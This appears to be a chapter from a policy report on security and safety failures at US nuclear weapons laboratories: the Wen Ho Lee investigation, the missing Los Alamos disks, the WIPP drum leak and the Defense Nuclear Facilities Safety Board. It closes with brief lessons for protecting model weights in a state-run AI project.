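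Seven of the ten tapes in the indictment were missing. Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000), citing the FBI and court testimony, put the number at nine of 15. According to the director's statement, Lee later made extra copies, which may explain the difference. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and thrown the missing ones away. FBI agents dug through the county landfill in late 2000 but did not find them.

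Experts disagreed about how valuable the files were. Stephen Younger, a senior Los Alamos manager, testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance". John Richter, a veteran weapon designer who testified for the defence, thought that nearly all of the underlying science was already public. Lee's lawyers also pointed out that the laboratory had given the files a lower-level handling label and had not formally classified them as secret. Younger's claim sounds inflated, but Richter's point applies only to the science, and the tapes also held the exact dimensions of tested American warheads, which are not in textbooks.

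The FBI could have found the files years earlier. In November 1996 its Albuquerque agents asked headquarters whether they could search Lee's computer. A senior FBI lawyer recalled advising a colleague that the agents would need a court order unless the computer displayed a warning about monitoring or Lee had signed a waiver. The colleague remembered only the part about the warning. The supervisor who passed the answer to Albuquerque left out both exceptions, and the agents concluded that they could do nothing without a surveillance order.

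In fact, Lee had signed a waiver in April 1995, and warnings appeared when he logged in. A laboratory official had given an FBI agent three documents about the monitoring of computers, but the agent put them in a file and later explained that he "got distracted". The agents also avoided the laboratory's computer staff, in case someone tipped Lee off, so they never spoke to the people who could have told them that a search was legal.

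The review team concluded that if agents had searched in 1996, they would have found most of what they found in 1999. Los Alamos scientists would have recognised the files as classified from their names alone. The FBI might also have stopped Lee from making the 1997 tape. When agents finally asked Lee for permission to search his office, in March 1999, he signed a consent form. In *Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood*, the FBI's spokesman responded to press reports about the review by crediting the indictment to FBI persistence. This is accurate for the last few months but overstates the FBI's persistence over the previous three years.

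### Why Lee kept his access

In the spring of 1996, senior officials at DOE and Los Alamos wanted to limit what Lee could see. The FBI asked them to leave him where he was, because any change might alert him. *Wen Ho Lee's Continuing Access to Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, also part of the Bellows report, describes alternatives that nobody seriously pursued, such as giving Lee an unclassified project or a teaching job. Charles Curtis, DOE's deputy secretary, took some comfort from his mistaken belief that the FBI was tapping Lee's phone, and nobody told him that it wasn't.

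X Division had a vault that held 50,000 classified documents. In 1996 the division asked to install a palm reader at the door, mainly to save money on custodians. Counterintelligence staff realised that the new system would let them exclude Lee without arousing his suspicion, but they did not tell the DOE officials who had to approve it. The officials rejected the request twice. More than a year later, FBI staff were still telling their superiors that the new controls were in place.

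Officials also reassured each other that Lee was working only on old codes. They confused his work with his access, which included the division's classified computer systems as well as the vault. The old codes would also have been new to other countries. In April 1997, FBI and laboratory staff met several times to discuss Lee's next assignment, and he made the tenth tape that month.

Louis Freeh, the FBI director, saw the problem within two weeks of first hearing about the case. On 12 August 1997, DOE's new deputy secretary, Elizabeth Moler, told him that the department had left Lee's access in place at the FBI's request. He told her to "take that right off the table". Moler thought Freeh was "freelancing", and she did nothing. The FBI repeated its new position to DOE or Los Alamos several times that autumn, but did not press the matter and never sent the letter it had drafted.

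Lee kept his access for another 16 months. In December 1998, Edward Curran, an FBI official who had become DOE's head of counterintelligence, first learned of Freeh's remark and of how much Lee could still access. Lee was out of X Division within about ten days.

### Fifty-nine charges and one plea

The case nearly collapsed again in early 1999. A DOE contractor had given Lee a polygraph test in December 1998 and reported that he had passed. On 2 February, DOE told the laboratory that he could return to his old job, but it reversed the decision the same day after the FBI's examiners disagreed about the test. On 7 March, FBI agents interrogated Lee and made threatening references to electrocution. Los Alamos fired him the next day for failing to report foreign contacts, mishandling classified material and trying to deceive managers.

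In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but did not charge him with passing it to anyone. The government argued that he was too dangerous to release while the tapes were missing, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case against bail weakened in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted that some of his earlier testimony had been wrong. On 13 September, Lee pleaded guilty to one count and promised to tell investigators what he had done with the tapes. The judge sentenced him to time served, apologised to him, and said that the officials responsible had embarrassed the country.

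Nobody has shown that Lee gave China anything. The FBI widened its search beyond Los Alamos in April 1999, and in 2000 it turned towards missile secrets and the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006). The government has never publicly identified the source of the W-88 information. But Lee deliberately moved some of the laboratory's most sensitive files to a place where outsiders could reach them, and he never gave a very convincing reason for needing so many of them on tape.

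### Whether DOE chose Lee because of his ethnicity

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said publicly that investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. Some of Lee's colleagues agreed. The best documentary evidence for this view is DOE's investigative plan of June 1995, which proposed to begin by identifying US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. The plan called this "a logical starting point" because China was known to recruit ethnic Chinese.

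The Bellows report describes the inquiry as "woefully inadequate" but rejects the allegation of bias. It found no sign that anyone had carried out the proposal to start with Chinese Americans. Investigators drew their lists from people who had access to W-88 information, had travelled to China or had hosted Chinese visitors. Of the twenty Livermore employees they listed, nine were born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The government deleted the equivalent passage about Los Alamos. The report also showed that several people had mentioned Lee to the investigators, usually because of his contact with the subject of an earlier espionage investigation.

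This is fairly good evidence that Lee's name came up for other reasons, but weaker evidence that his ethnicity made no difference afterwards. Investigators who already believed that China recruited ethnic Chinese would probably have found Lee a more convincing suspect than a colleague with a similar travel record, even if they put both on the list. The review also covered only the investigation, not the decisions to prosecute Lee and hold him in solitary confinement. His lawyers argued that the prosecution was discriminatory, and the judge ordered the government to give him relevant documents. The plea agreement came before the documents were due, so no court decided the question.

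### The Rudman panel

Ten days after Los Alamos fired Lee, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine the laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, led a four-member panel that included the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel had 90 days. With their staff, the members interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed over 700 documents and visited five sites. Officials spoke on condition of anonymity, which probably made them franker but means readers cannot check much of what they said.

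The panel's report, published in June 1999, called DOE "a dysfunctional bureaucracy". The panel's first complaint was that nobody was clearly responsible for security. When it asked senior officials whom they reported to, they usually answered, "It depends." Sandia had recently answered to nine different DOE security organisations. With authority so divided, DOE spent its security money oddly. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed guard, while the whole department spent $2.3 million on counterintelligence in 1997, against a budget of $3.7 million.

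The panel also thought that officials had learned to defeat reforms by waiting. DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years and a major reorganisation every two or three years. A task force recommended security reforms in 1990, but they lapsed after the next administration arrived. Curtis drew up another list in 1996, and DOE dropped it when he left. In February 1998, Clinton issued PDD-61, a directive ordering the department to overhaul counterintelligence. DOE did not send the laboratories its implementation plan until more than a year later, four days before Lee lost his job.

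Finally, the panel blamed a culture in which scientists and managers treated security with anything from grudging acceptance to "smug disregard". Some staff had clearances only for convenience, such as a shorter walk from the car park. The panel thought that good attitudes to security would protect secrets better than any law or organisation chart, but that attitudes would take a long time to change.

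The panel nevertheless recommended a reorganisation, because it had concluded that DOE could not reform itself. Congress could either move the weapons programme into a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, like the National Security Agency within the Defense Department, or create a fully independent agency like NASA. The members disagreed about which was better, but all opposed giving the laboratories to the Defense Department.

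The panel's diagnosis of DOE is persuasive because so many earlier inquiries had found the same faults. Its argument for the remedies is weaker. The panel cited the respectable security records of NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as "a controlled experiment of a sort". But neither agency designs nuclear weapons, and a foreign intelligence service would not try as hard to penetrate them as it would DOE. The panel also looked mainly at DOE, while many of the worst mistakes in the Lee case happened at the FBI or when one agency passed information to another. Creating a new agency would not have ensured that the FBI learned of Lee's waiver.

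### What Congress created, and how it turned out

Congress chose to create a semi-autonomous agency, NNSA, in a law passed in the autumn of 1999. The agency opened on 1 March 2000. Its administrator runs the weapons laboratories and factories and reports to the energy secretary, but other DOE officials cannot give orders to NNSA's staff. The law also gave NNSA its own heads of security and counterintelligence, while the secretary continued to set policy for the whole department.

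Clinton signed the law but disliked it because he thought it blurred the secretary's responsibility. He told Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, to do the administrator's job himself and to let DOE officials hold parallel posts in NNSA. This would have undone much of NNSA's separation from the department. Congress objected and later banned the dual appointments. The first administrator, General John Gordon, took over in mid-2000.

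Later reviews were mostly unfavourable. GAO reported in 2007 that NNSA had made some progress on security but that the two organisations had still not worked out how a separate agency should operate inside the department. By then Congress had already reversed part of its own design by putting the two counterintelligence offices back together. A bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy said in 2009 that NNSA had not met its founders' hopes. In 2014 a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, concluded that the reform had failed. (Much of their criticism concerned the government's dealings with its contractors.)

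The critics disagreed about what to do instead. The 2009 commission wanted NNSA to have more independence from DOE, while the 2014 panel wanted to bring it back under the secretary's direct control, in a department whose name and leadership would reflect the importance of nuclear weapons. Congress adopted neither proposal. Semi-autonomy seems to have combined some of the disadvantages of both arrangements. NNSA needed its own support staff, but DOE's staff kept many overlapping responsibilities, and officials now had grounds to dispute where one organisation's authority ended and the other's began.

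The evidence that PDD-61 worked is stronger, at least in the Lee case. It put Curran, an FBI official, in charge of DOE's counterintelligence and had him report directly to the secretary. Curran took eight months to learn the facts about Lee's access, but then acted on them almost at once. Before he arrived, DOE officials had known for about two years that a suspected spy still had access to weapon secrets.

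### The cost to science

The Rudman panel had warned against driving foreign-born scientists away. By 1995, non-citizens were earning 40 per cent of the science and engineering doctorates at American universities, and the laboratories needed to recruit from this group. Congress and DOE nevertheless responded to the scandal by placing new restrictions on foreign visitors and greatly expanding polygraph testing.

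Many Asian American employees felt they were all under suspicion. A DOE task force on racial profiling heard complaints about distrust and blocked promotions. In 2000 two Asian American academic organisations urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the national laboratories, and news reports described applicants staying away, particularly from Los Alamos. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Lee case, because private employers were also competing fiercely for people with computing skills then, and some of the complaints about promotion were older than the scandal.

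Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a commission on how the laboratories could do both science and security. It reported in 2002 that DOE's policies risked damaging both. The commissioners found that responsibility was still confused two years after NNSA opened, that scientists and security officials distrusted each other, and that the department often reacted to the latest incident without working out which secrets mattered most. They recommended making laboratory directors responsible for science and security together, and concentrating protection on the greatest risks.

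Rudman's panel and Hamre's commission both wanted clearer responsibility, but the panel mostly saw scientists as people who resisted security, while the commission thought security depended on their cooperation. Scientists knew best which information was sensitive and were most likely to notice a colleague behaving strangely. The Lee case gives some support to the commission's view, because investigators avoided asking the Los Alamos scientists who could have recognised his files or corrected the account of what China had learned.

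A state-run AI project could avoid some of these mistakes fairly easily. It could have everyone agree to monitoring on their first day and make sure that investigators knew about the agreement. It could also assign someone to review the logs of large file transfers, since Lee's copying left records that nobody read for years. When an employee came under suspicion, managers would need to check which model weights and training code that person could access, as well as what they were working on. Keeping the trust of foreign-born researchers, who make up a large part of the AI workforce, would be harder. Many could leave for a private company or another country if the project treated their ancestry as a reason for suspicion.

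## Missing disks at Los Alamos, 2000–2007

A year after Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, whose missing tapes have never been found, the laboratory lost track of two hard drives full of weapon data. Two more scares followed, in 2004 and 2006. All three involved pocket-sized storage. After the first, the laboratory tried to count these devices more accurately, but that effort caused the second scare and did not prevent the third.

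### Two hard drives behind a copier

The drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), whose scientists fly out at short notice to find and disarm nuclear devices. NEST kept three identical kits in a vault in X Division, where Lee had worked. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), a review for the president and the energy secretary, warned that the data could help an enemy design a nuclear weapon.

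The vault was the main protection. The laboratory's director told senators that 26 people could enter it alone and another 57 with an escort (Browne, 2000, *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). Nobody had to record who went in or what they took out, unless an item was leaving the wider security area. The government had once required an inventory of every secret document, but the work grew with the volume of paper. The government dropped the rule for secret Restricted Data in 1992, and Los Alamos stopped taking inventory the following year. A congressman complained that the city library in Menominee, Michigan, had a better tracking system (Route Fifty, 2000, *Los Alamos stumbles again on security*).

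On the evening of 7 May 2000, with a wildfire approaching, two NEST members went to move a kit somewhere safer and found its drives gone. They replaced the drives with ones from another kit, as Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000) recounts, and told no senior manager. The fire then closed the laboratory for two weeks. Staff were supposed to report such a loss within eight hours, but X Division's managers did not hear about it until 31 May, and Browne until 1 June. Some employees argued to Baker and Hamilton that the drives were not "missing" until 30 May, when staff established that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Laboratory managers rejected this argument.

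Security staff interviewed 85 people 200 times in all. On 16 June, investigators found the drives behind a copier, in a room they had already searched repeatedly. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* thought that whoever had the drives was afraid to come forward and had dropped them there. *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (Orr, 2000) reported that the FBI believed they had disappeared around 28 March, about six weeks before anyone noticed. The FBI closed the case in January 2001 without finding out who had moved the drives.

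The penalties were mild. Broad reported in the New York Times that the university proposed disciplining people as senior as Browne because of the three-week delay in telling him. The university ultimately disciplined some staff but fired no one, according to CBS News' *Los Alamos Scientists Disciplined*. DOE extended the university's contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore by three years in the same week that the FBI gave up its investigation, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001). However, the new terms let DOE withhold the university's whole fee for security failures.

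Baker and Hamilton found that nobody was sure who was responsible for NEST's security. Some DOE officials thought it was the laboratory, the laboratory's managers thought it was DOE, and the laboratory's security staff thought NEST was exempt from their normal oversight. The reviewers also thought fear of punishment discouraged people from reporting mistakes, and wanted DOE to abandon its "zero tolerance" policy. One employee told them to offer an amnesty if they wanted the truth about the drives. Fear would explain why staff kept quiet in May and why the drives turned up behind a copier, although nobody has proved that it was the cause.

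Browne changed the vault combinations, shortened the access lists, expanded entry logging and began putting bar codes on high-capacity storage media. With these measures, someone would probably have noticed the loss sooner. But investigators could not have learned from any inventory whether someone had copied the drives before returning them. Baker and Hamilton also recommended encryption, which would have made a missing drive much less alarming.

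### Two disks that never existed

The bar codes soon led to new mistakes. In October 2002, staff found that one was attached to an empty metal carrier that might once have held a hard drive. The worker who had attached the bar code admitted that he had not looked inside the carrier, according to OODA Loop (2003), so the laboratory could not tell whether it had lost a drive. In late 2003, the laboratory lost track of ten disks. The Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* reported that staff might have destroyed them without logging it.

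On 7 July 2004, the laboratory reported two more classified disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July, the new director, Peter Nanos, suspended all but critical work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) gives the fullest account of what followed.

The disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes "in anticipation of the creation of disks" they never made, according to a DOE memo quoted by The Spokesman-Review. GAO adds that the employees responsible later falsified the inventory to hide the error. Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004) noted that by mid-August 2004 a New Mexico television station was reporting that the disks were an accounting mistake. DOE said so publicly only in late January 2005, and said the FBI agreed.

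The stoppage officially lasted more than ten months, until 27 May 2005, but most people returned to normal work much sooner. Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. The 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, had all resumed by 18 August 2004. Most of the 18 riskiest, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, resumed between October 2004 and February 2005.

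### What the stoppage cost

The laboratory estimated the cost of the stoppage at $121 million, while NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million. The figures differ so much because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people spent on it. GAO illustrates the two methods with an imaginary unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40 per cent of their time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on medium-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work.

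| Stage of the restart | Laboratory's daily cost | NNSA's daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has resumed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work has resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and medium-risk work has resumed | $1,000 | $10,000 |

NNSA also included $154 million for management and other support. The laboratory counted support work only while that work was suspended. Without that limit, its estimate would have been about $155 million. The true cost was probably between that and $370 million, at a laboratory that spent about $2 billion a year. Other DOE sites reported spending another $13.2 million because the department had ordered them to stop using classified disks and removable drives until they had counted them all.

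Almost all the delayed programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. The final design review for the refurbished W76, a submarine warhead, was three months late, and an X-ray machine for studying test implosions was six months late. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, which have to be replaced regularly in every warhead, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. The stoppage also delayed safety work at Pantex, which waited about three months for the final hazard analysis of one weapon and six months for another. The main reason was that the information for these analyses was on disks that nobody could use.

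Los Alamos fired four people and punished eight others over the disks and the laser accident, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Safety and Security Breaches at Los Alamos Nuclear Lab Cost 5 Their Jobs* reported that the laboratory dismissed five people, and put ten others on leave and then cleared them. Many scientists were bitter about how Nanos had handled the affair. Rhonald Keinigs, a weapons scientist, said Nanos had "sowed the seeds of discontent".

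DOE cut the university's fee for 2004 by $5.8 million, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks that triggered Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005). This was two-thirds of the $8.7 million it could have earned, CBS News reported. But the government paid nearly all of the cost of the stoppage. NNSA challenged only $14.3 million of it, and was still disputing that amount with the university in November 2005.

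Nanos had reasons for stopping work besides the disks. The laboratory recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. The reviews before the restart found 430 problems that staff had to fix first and 3,047 that could wait. NNSA's local manager supported the decision, although he had earlier discussed a series of smaller stoppages at individual facilities. The smaller stoppages would probably have been better, because two missing disks were a poor reason to suspend unclassified office work, and the laboratory still had at least three serious safety incidents after the full stoppage began.

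### The archivist's flash drive

The laboratory also cut its classified removable media from more than 80,000 pieces in 2003 to 20,000 by March 2005. It kept these in 20 central libraries. Security specialists ran the libraries and checked them daily at first, then weekly.

On 17 October 2006, police answered a call at a trailer park in Los Alamos. They found several hundred pages with classified markings and a flash drive with images of classified documents in the home of a former archivist for one of the laboratory's subcontractors. The archivist had spent months scanning weapon documents into a searchable electronic archive. The laboratory learned of the loss only because the police were investigating drugs.

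In *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, DOE's inspector general (Friedman 2006) found that a rule against such copying had existed for seven years. In 1999, after the Lee case, the energy secretary ordered the weapons laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified devices, and the order specifically mentioned computer ports. But DOE never wrote the order into its general security policy, and Los Alamos applied it unevenly. Some offices covered their ports with tamper-evident tape or disabled them with software. In the vault where the archivist worked, all the classified computers' ports that could have been used for copying were open.

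Locking the computer racks would probably have been enough to protect the files. The laboratory bought locking racks for its classified computers after a security scare in 2002, but officials later decided that racks inside vaults could stay unlocked because the computers in them contained no removable media. That was true, so there was no media in the racks to inventory, but anyone could plug in a flash drive that was not on any inventory.

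The archivist also had permission to use a classified printer, although the job was only to scan and index. The room was so noisy that colleagues could not hear the printer running. A system administrator had let the scanning staff reset the machines themselves, so colleagues were used to seeing them at the computer racks. System administrators often also served as security officers. When Friedman's team asked how common this was, the laboratory had data for about 80 per cent of its organisations. Of the security officers it had identified, 62 per cent could have been supervising their own work.

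In the spring of 2006, staff in a "diskless computer discussion group" had warned in emails that anyone could easily connect a storage device to an open port and copy files onto it. The emails also went to NNSA's site office, which had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the laboratory's classified systems and never had time to visit them. DOE's independent inspectors normally came every two years but had not completed an inspection for about four years, partly because of the 2004 stoppage over two disks that never existed. An inspection might have found the open ports.

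The archivist pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2007 and received probation. Linton Brooks, the NNSA administrator who had cut the university's fee, lost his job that January. DOE proposed fines of $3 million for the university and $300,000 for Los Alamos National Security, the company that had taken over the laboratory in June 2006 after DOE opened the contract to competition.

### Taking away the disks

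A diskless workstation has no drive of its own. The files stay on a server in a locked room, and the user works on them over a network. When the user logs off, there is no disk at the desk to lock up or lose. The laboratory can then destroy its old disks and close some of the vaults that held them. Technicians still have to block the workstation's spare ports, because otherwise a user could copy files to a flash drive.

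Los Alamos made more progress with the disks than with the rest of this plan. In 2005 it expected a larger classified network to bring the number of removable items below 5,000. But Browne had counted 96 vaults in 2000, and Friedman counted 139 "vault-type rooms" in 2006, though the two may have used different definitions. After the police search, managers told Friedman that they had secured nearly all the vulnerable ports, collected the flash drives and ordered staff to lock the racks. His team did not have time to check that the work was complete.

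Money was part of the problem. The university had not implemented most of NNSA's computer security requirements, and in September 2006 the directors of all three weapons laboratories protested against a coming 30 per cent cut in computer security funding. Auditors were still unsatisfied two years later, when GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) called for long-term strategies to improve security. Lobsenz's *Despite Big Spending, Los Alamos Cyber Weaknesses Remain* describes a later GAO review, which found that the laboratory had spent $433 million on its classified network since 2001. Only about a tenth of that had gone to its core cyber security programme, and "significant weaknesses" remained.

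Diskless computing would have prevented the 2004 false alarm, because there would have been no disks to miscount. With blocked ports, it would also have stopped the archivist from using a flash drive, but not from printing the pages. NEST was a harder case because its members needed the data in the field. Baker and Hamilton suggested sending it to them over secure communications links, which would work only where the team could get a connection.

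A state-run AI project should keep its model weights on central servers, give researchers workstations that cannot store them, and limit how much data can leave the building, because counting copies of the weights would tell it little. Managers should also decide in advance what to stop when something seems to be missing. They might need to freeze one storage system while alignment researchers keep testing models elsewhere. They would hear about a lost drive sooner if the person who lost it did not expect to be fired for reporting it.

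## Los Alamos safety failures and the board that could only advise

Safety problems continued at Los Alamos after the 2004 stoppage. Over the next decade, staff packed a waste drum that burst in an underground repository, and the director halted most work in the plutonium building because people kept breaking the rules that prevent chain reactions. An independent federal board had been sending inspectors to the building for years. The board could inspect almost anything and publish its findings, but it could not order anyone to stop work.

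### Cat litter and nitrates

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) near Carlsbad, New Mexico, is a repository in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. DOE has used it since 1999 to bury drums of tools, clothing, sludge and other waste from the weapons programme, contaminated with plutonium and similar elements.

At 11:14 p.m. on 14 February 2014, plutonium and americium began leaking from at least one container, according to DOE's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015). Nobody was underground. The ventilation system switched to filters, but its dampers leaked, and a small amount of radioactive material reached the surface. Managers did not tell staff to take shelter until the next morning, after the day shift had arrived. East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump* reported that 21 workers tested positive for low-level exposure.

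DOE's investigators could not go underground at first, so they began with the leak to the surface and the site's response to it. Their report, *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), blamed poor maintenance, weak management and a failure to understand the hazard. The investigators took another year to explain why the drum had burst.

The drum came from Los Alamos and contained nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium. Nitrates supply oxygen to anything that can burn, which is why gunpowder contains them. Some of the salts were damp, and WIPP does not accept loose liquid, so staff had to mix in an absorbent. Tests had shown that enough of a mineral absorbent would also make the salts safe, because minerals such as zeolite do not burn. Many brands of cat litter are made of these minerals, but Los Alamos used one made of wheat, which can burn.

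The drum therefore held both a fuel and a source of oxygen. Staff had also neutralised acid in the waste with another organic chemical, which added to the fuel. The mixture reacted slowly at first and gave off a little heat. Heat speeds up such reactions, and the packed drum trapped most of it. About ten weeks after staff sealed the drum, the reaction accelerated out of control and gas pressure forced the lid open. DOE's investigators confirmed that organic material and nitrate salts had caused the release, according to the Health Physics Society's *DOE Report on February 2014 WIPP Accident* (2015). Scientists from other national laboratories studied the drum separately and largely agreed, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team* recounts.

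DOE's Carlsbad office had asked for a mineral absorbent, but when Los Alamos revised its packing procedure in 2012, it specified an organic one, probably because someone had misheard or mistyped "inorganic". The laboratory approved the revision without properly checking that the ingredients were compatible, which a chemist could have done in a few minutes. Workers later saw some drums foam and give off orange smoke, and supervisors told them to wait until it stopped. The laboratory was also in a hurry because, after a wildfire came close to the storage area, it had promised the state that it would remove 3,706 cubic metres of waste by June 2014.

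DOE sent investigators to both WIPP and Los Alamos (DOE, 2015). They concluded that the accident was preventable and that federal officials shared the blame with the contractors, according to World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015). DOE had a field office at each end of the drum's journey, and either could have caught the mistake. New Mexico also regulated the waste under a legally binding permit, which Los Alamos violated. The state punished the violation afterwards, but it had relied on the laboratory to know what was in the drums.

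WIPP did not bury any more waste until January 2017, almost three years after the accident. In its first recovery plan, DOE estimated the cost at roughly $240 million, plus up to about $300 million for new ventilation. GAO later found that the restart had cost $64 million more than planned and was about nine months late. The Los Angeles Times estimated in 2016 that the total could exceed $2 billion, counting the cost of running the plant for several extra years. Several hundred other drums contained the same mixture, and Los Alamos had to treat the ones it still held.

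DOE tightened its checks on the chemistry of waste, but problems continued. In April 2018, four drums of old waste burst at its Idaho site after a different reaction. At WIPP, inspectors reported two near misses in August 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

### Eight plutonium rods on a table

Los Alamos makes plutonium cores for warheads in a building called PF-4. To prevent accidents like those of 1945 and 1946, criticality specialists study each job and set limits on how much material may be in one place and how far apart batches must be. Breaking a limit counts as an infraction, even if the material was never close to a chain reaction.

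In August 2011, technicians in PF-4 put eight plutonium rods side by side on a table to photograph them. They were proud of the work and hoped to impress their bosses, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017). A few more rods could have started a chain reaction. A supervisor came back from lunch, saw the rods and had someone move them apart, but the rules required everyone to leave, because hands and bodies reflect neutrons, as the blocks did in Daghlian's accident.

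The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, found that many of the laboratory's criticality specialists quit after the incident, frustrated that managers did not take their advice seriously. Their departure made the problem harder to fix, because the limits for hundreds of jobs needed revising and few people anywhere are qualified to do it.

The trouble was not confined to one photograph. In 2012, Los Alamos found fuel rods in another building that its tracking systems did not list, and it suspended work in two PF-4 vault rooms because the safety studies had not properly considered how material in neighbouring storage places might interact. Both cases appear in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Excellence Unfulfilled at the LANL’s Plutonium Facility* (2013), a campaign group's digest of federal inspectors' reports. The laboratory recorded 16 criticality infractions in 2011,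 15 in 2012 and another 15 in the first half of 2013, according to a trade-press article reproduced in Los Alamos Study Group's *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4*. (A rising count can also mean that people are reporting more honestly, but the inspectors did not read it that way.)

On 27 June 2013, the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused PF-4's main work. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013*, by the inspectors Davis and Verhaagen (2013), attributed the decision to problems found in reviews of procedures and criticality safety. Their next weekly report, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013), explained that staff could still move nuclear material if necessary to make it safe.

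The restart took years. In December 2013, NNSA (2013) was still describing its plan for resuming work. DOE's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016) examined whether the corrections had worked. Los Alamos and NNSA eventually announced that PF-4 had fully restarted, but the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* reported that it was only partly active. James McConnell, then NNSA's head of safety, told the Center's reporters, "What we didn't have was the quality program that we want."

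### What the Board can and cannot do

The inspectors at Los Alamos worked for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) recounts how DOE and its predecessors kept outsiders from overseeing safety at the weapons plants for most of the Cold War, which harmed workers, neighbours and the land. Congress created the Board in 1988, after revelations about conditions at the plants.

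The board is supposed to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to DNFSB. A technical staff, including inspectors based at the main sites, does most of the work.

The law gives the Board three main powers. The energy secretary must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to the buildings, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The Board can hold hearings and publish its findings, provided it keeps protected information secret. It can send the secretary a formal recommendation, which the secretary must answer in public. The secretary may accept it and produce a plan, or reject it and give reasons.

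But the Board cannot fine a contractor, close a building or refuse permission for a new one. The Atomic Energy Act describes the secretary of energy as both "operator and regulator" of the sites, a phrase Sosson (2026) used with a DOE audience in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. The Board oversees the plants where workers dismantle nuclear weapons, but not the safety of the weapons themselves.

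In 2019, for example, the Board recommended better protection for workers at Savannah River's tritium plant, where a fire after an earthquake could expose people nearby to large doses of radiation. DOE rejected the recommendation. The Board could only ask for yearly reports on what DOE was doing instead.

### Warnings about the plutonium building

The Board's best-known warning about PF-4, in 2009, also concerned earthquakes. It calculated from the laboratory's own safety analysis that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose people outside the site to more than a hundred times DOE's guideline dose. DOE accepted the Board's recommendation, and Los Alamos removed combustible material, put more plutonium in strong containers and reinforced parts of the building. These changes reduced the risk considerably, but the Board and DOE kept arguing about whether the building would withstand an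 earthquake. The Board's chairman, Peter Winokur, raised the issue again with the new energy secretary in June 2013, a week before McMillan stopped work, according to Nuclear Weapons & Materials Monitor's *Los Alamos Pauses Plutonium Work at PF-4 Amid Concerns*.

McMillan made the decision to stop work, though the Board probably made the problem harder to ignore. Its staff had reviewed the criticality programme in May, and the laboratory had already stopped work in one room where they had found a problem. In a letter of 15 July, DNFSB (2013) reported "significant non-compliances" with DOE's rules and industry standards, and described some of the faults as long-standing ones that federal overseers should have caught. NNSA said that the laboratory and federal officials shared the Board's concerns. Still, nearly two years passed between the photograph and the stoppage, and a body with the power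 to close the building might have acted sooner.

In June 2026 a fire broke out in a PF-4 glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reported that it was the fourth preventable glove box fire there since 2023, by the Board's count, and that most of the building's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require. The Board has been much better at finding hazards in PF-4 than at getting them fixed.

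### The 2018 order

In May 2018, DOE issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's contact with DOE contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The order also let DOE decide what access the Board needed and withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

At a public hearing the Board held that August, its staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety at the plutonium building (Insurance Journal, 2018). DOE officials denied that their approach to safety had changed and refused to suspend the order.

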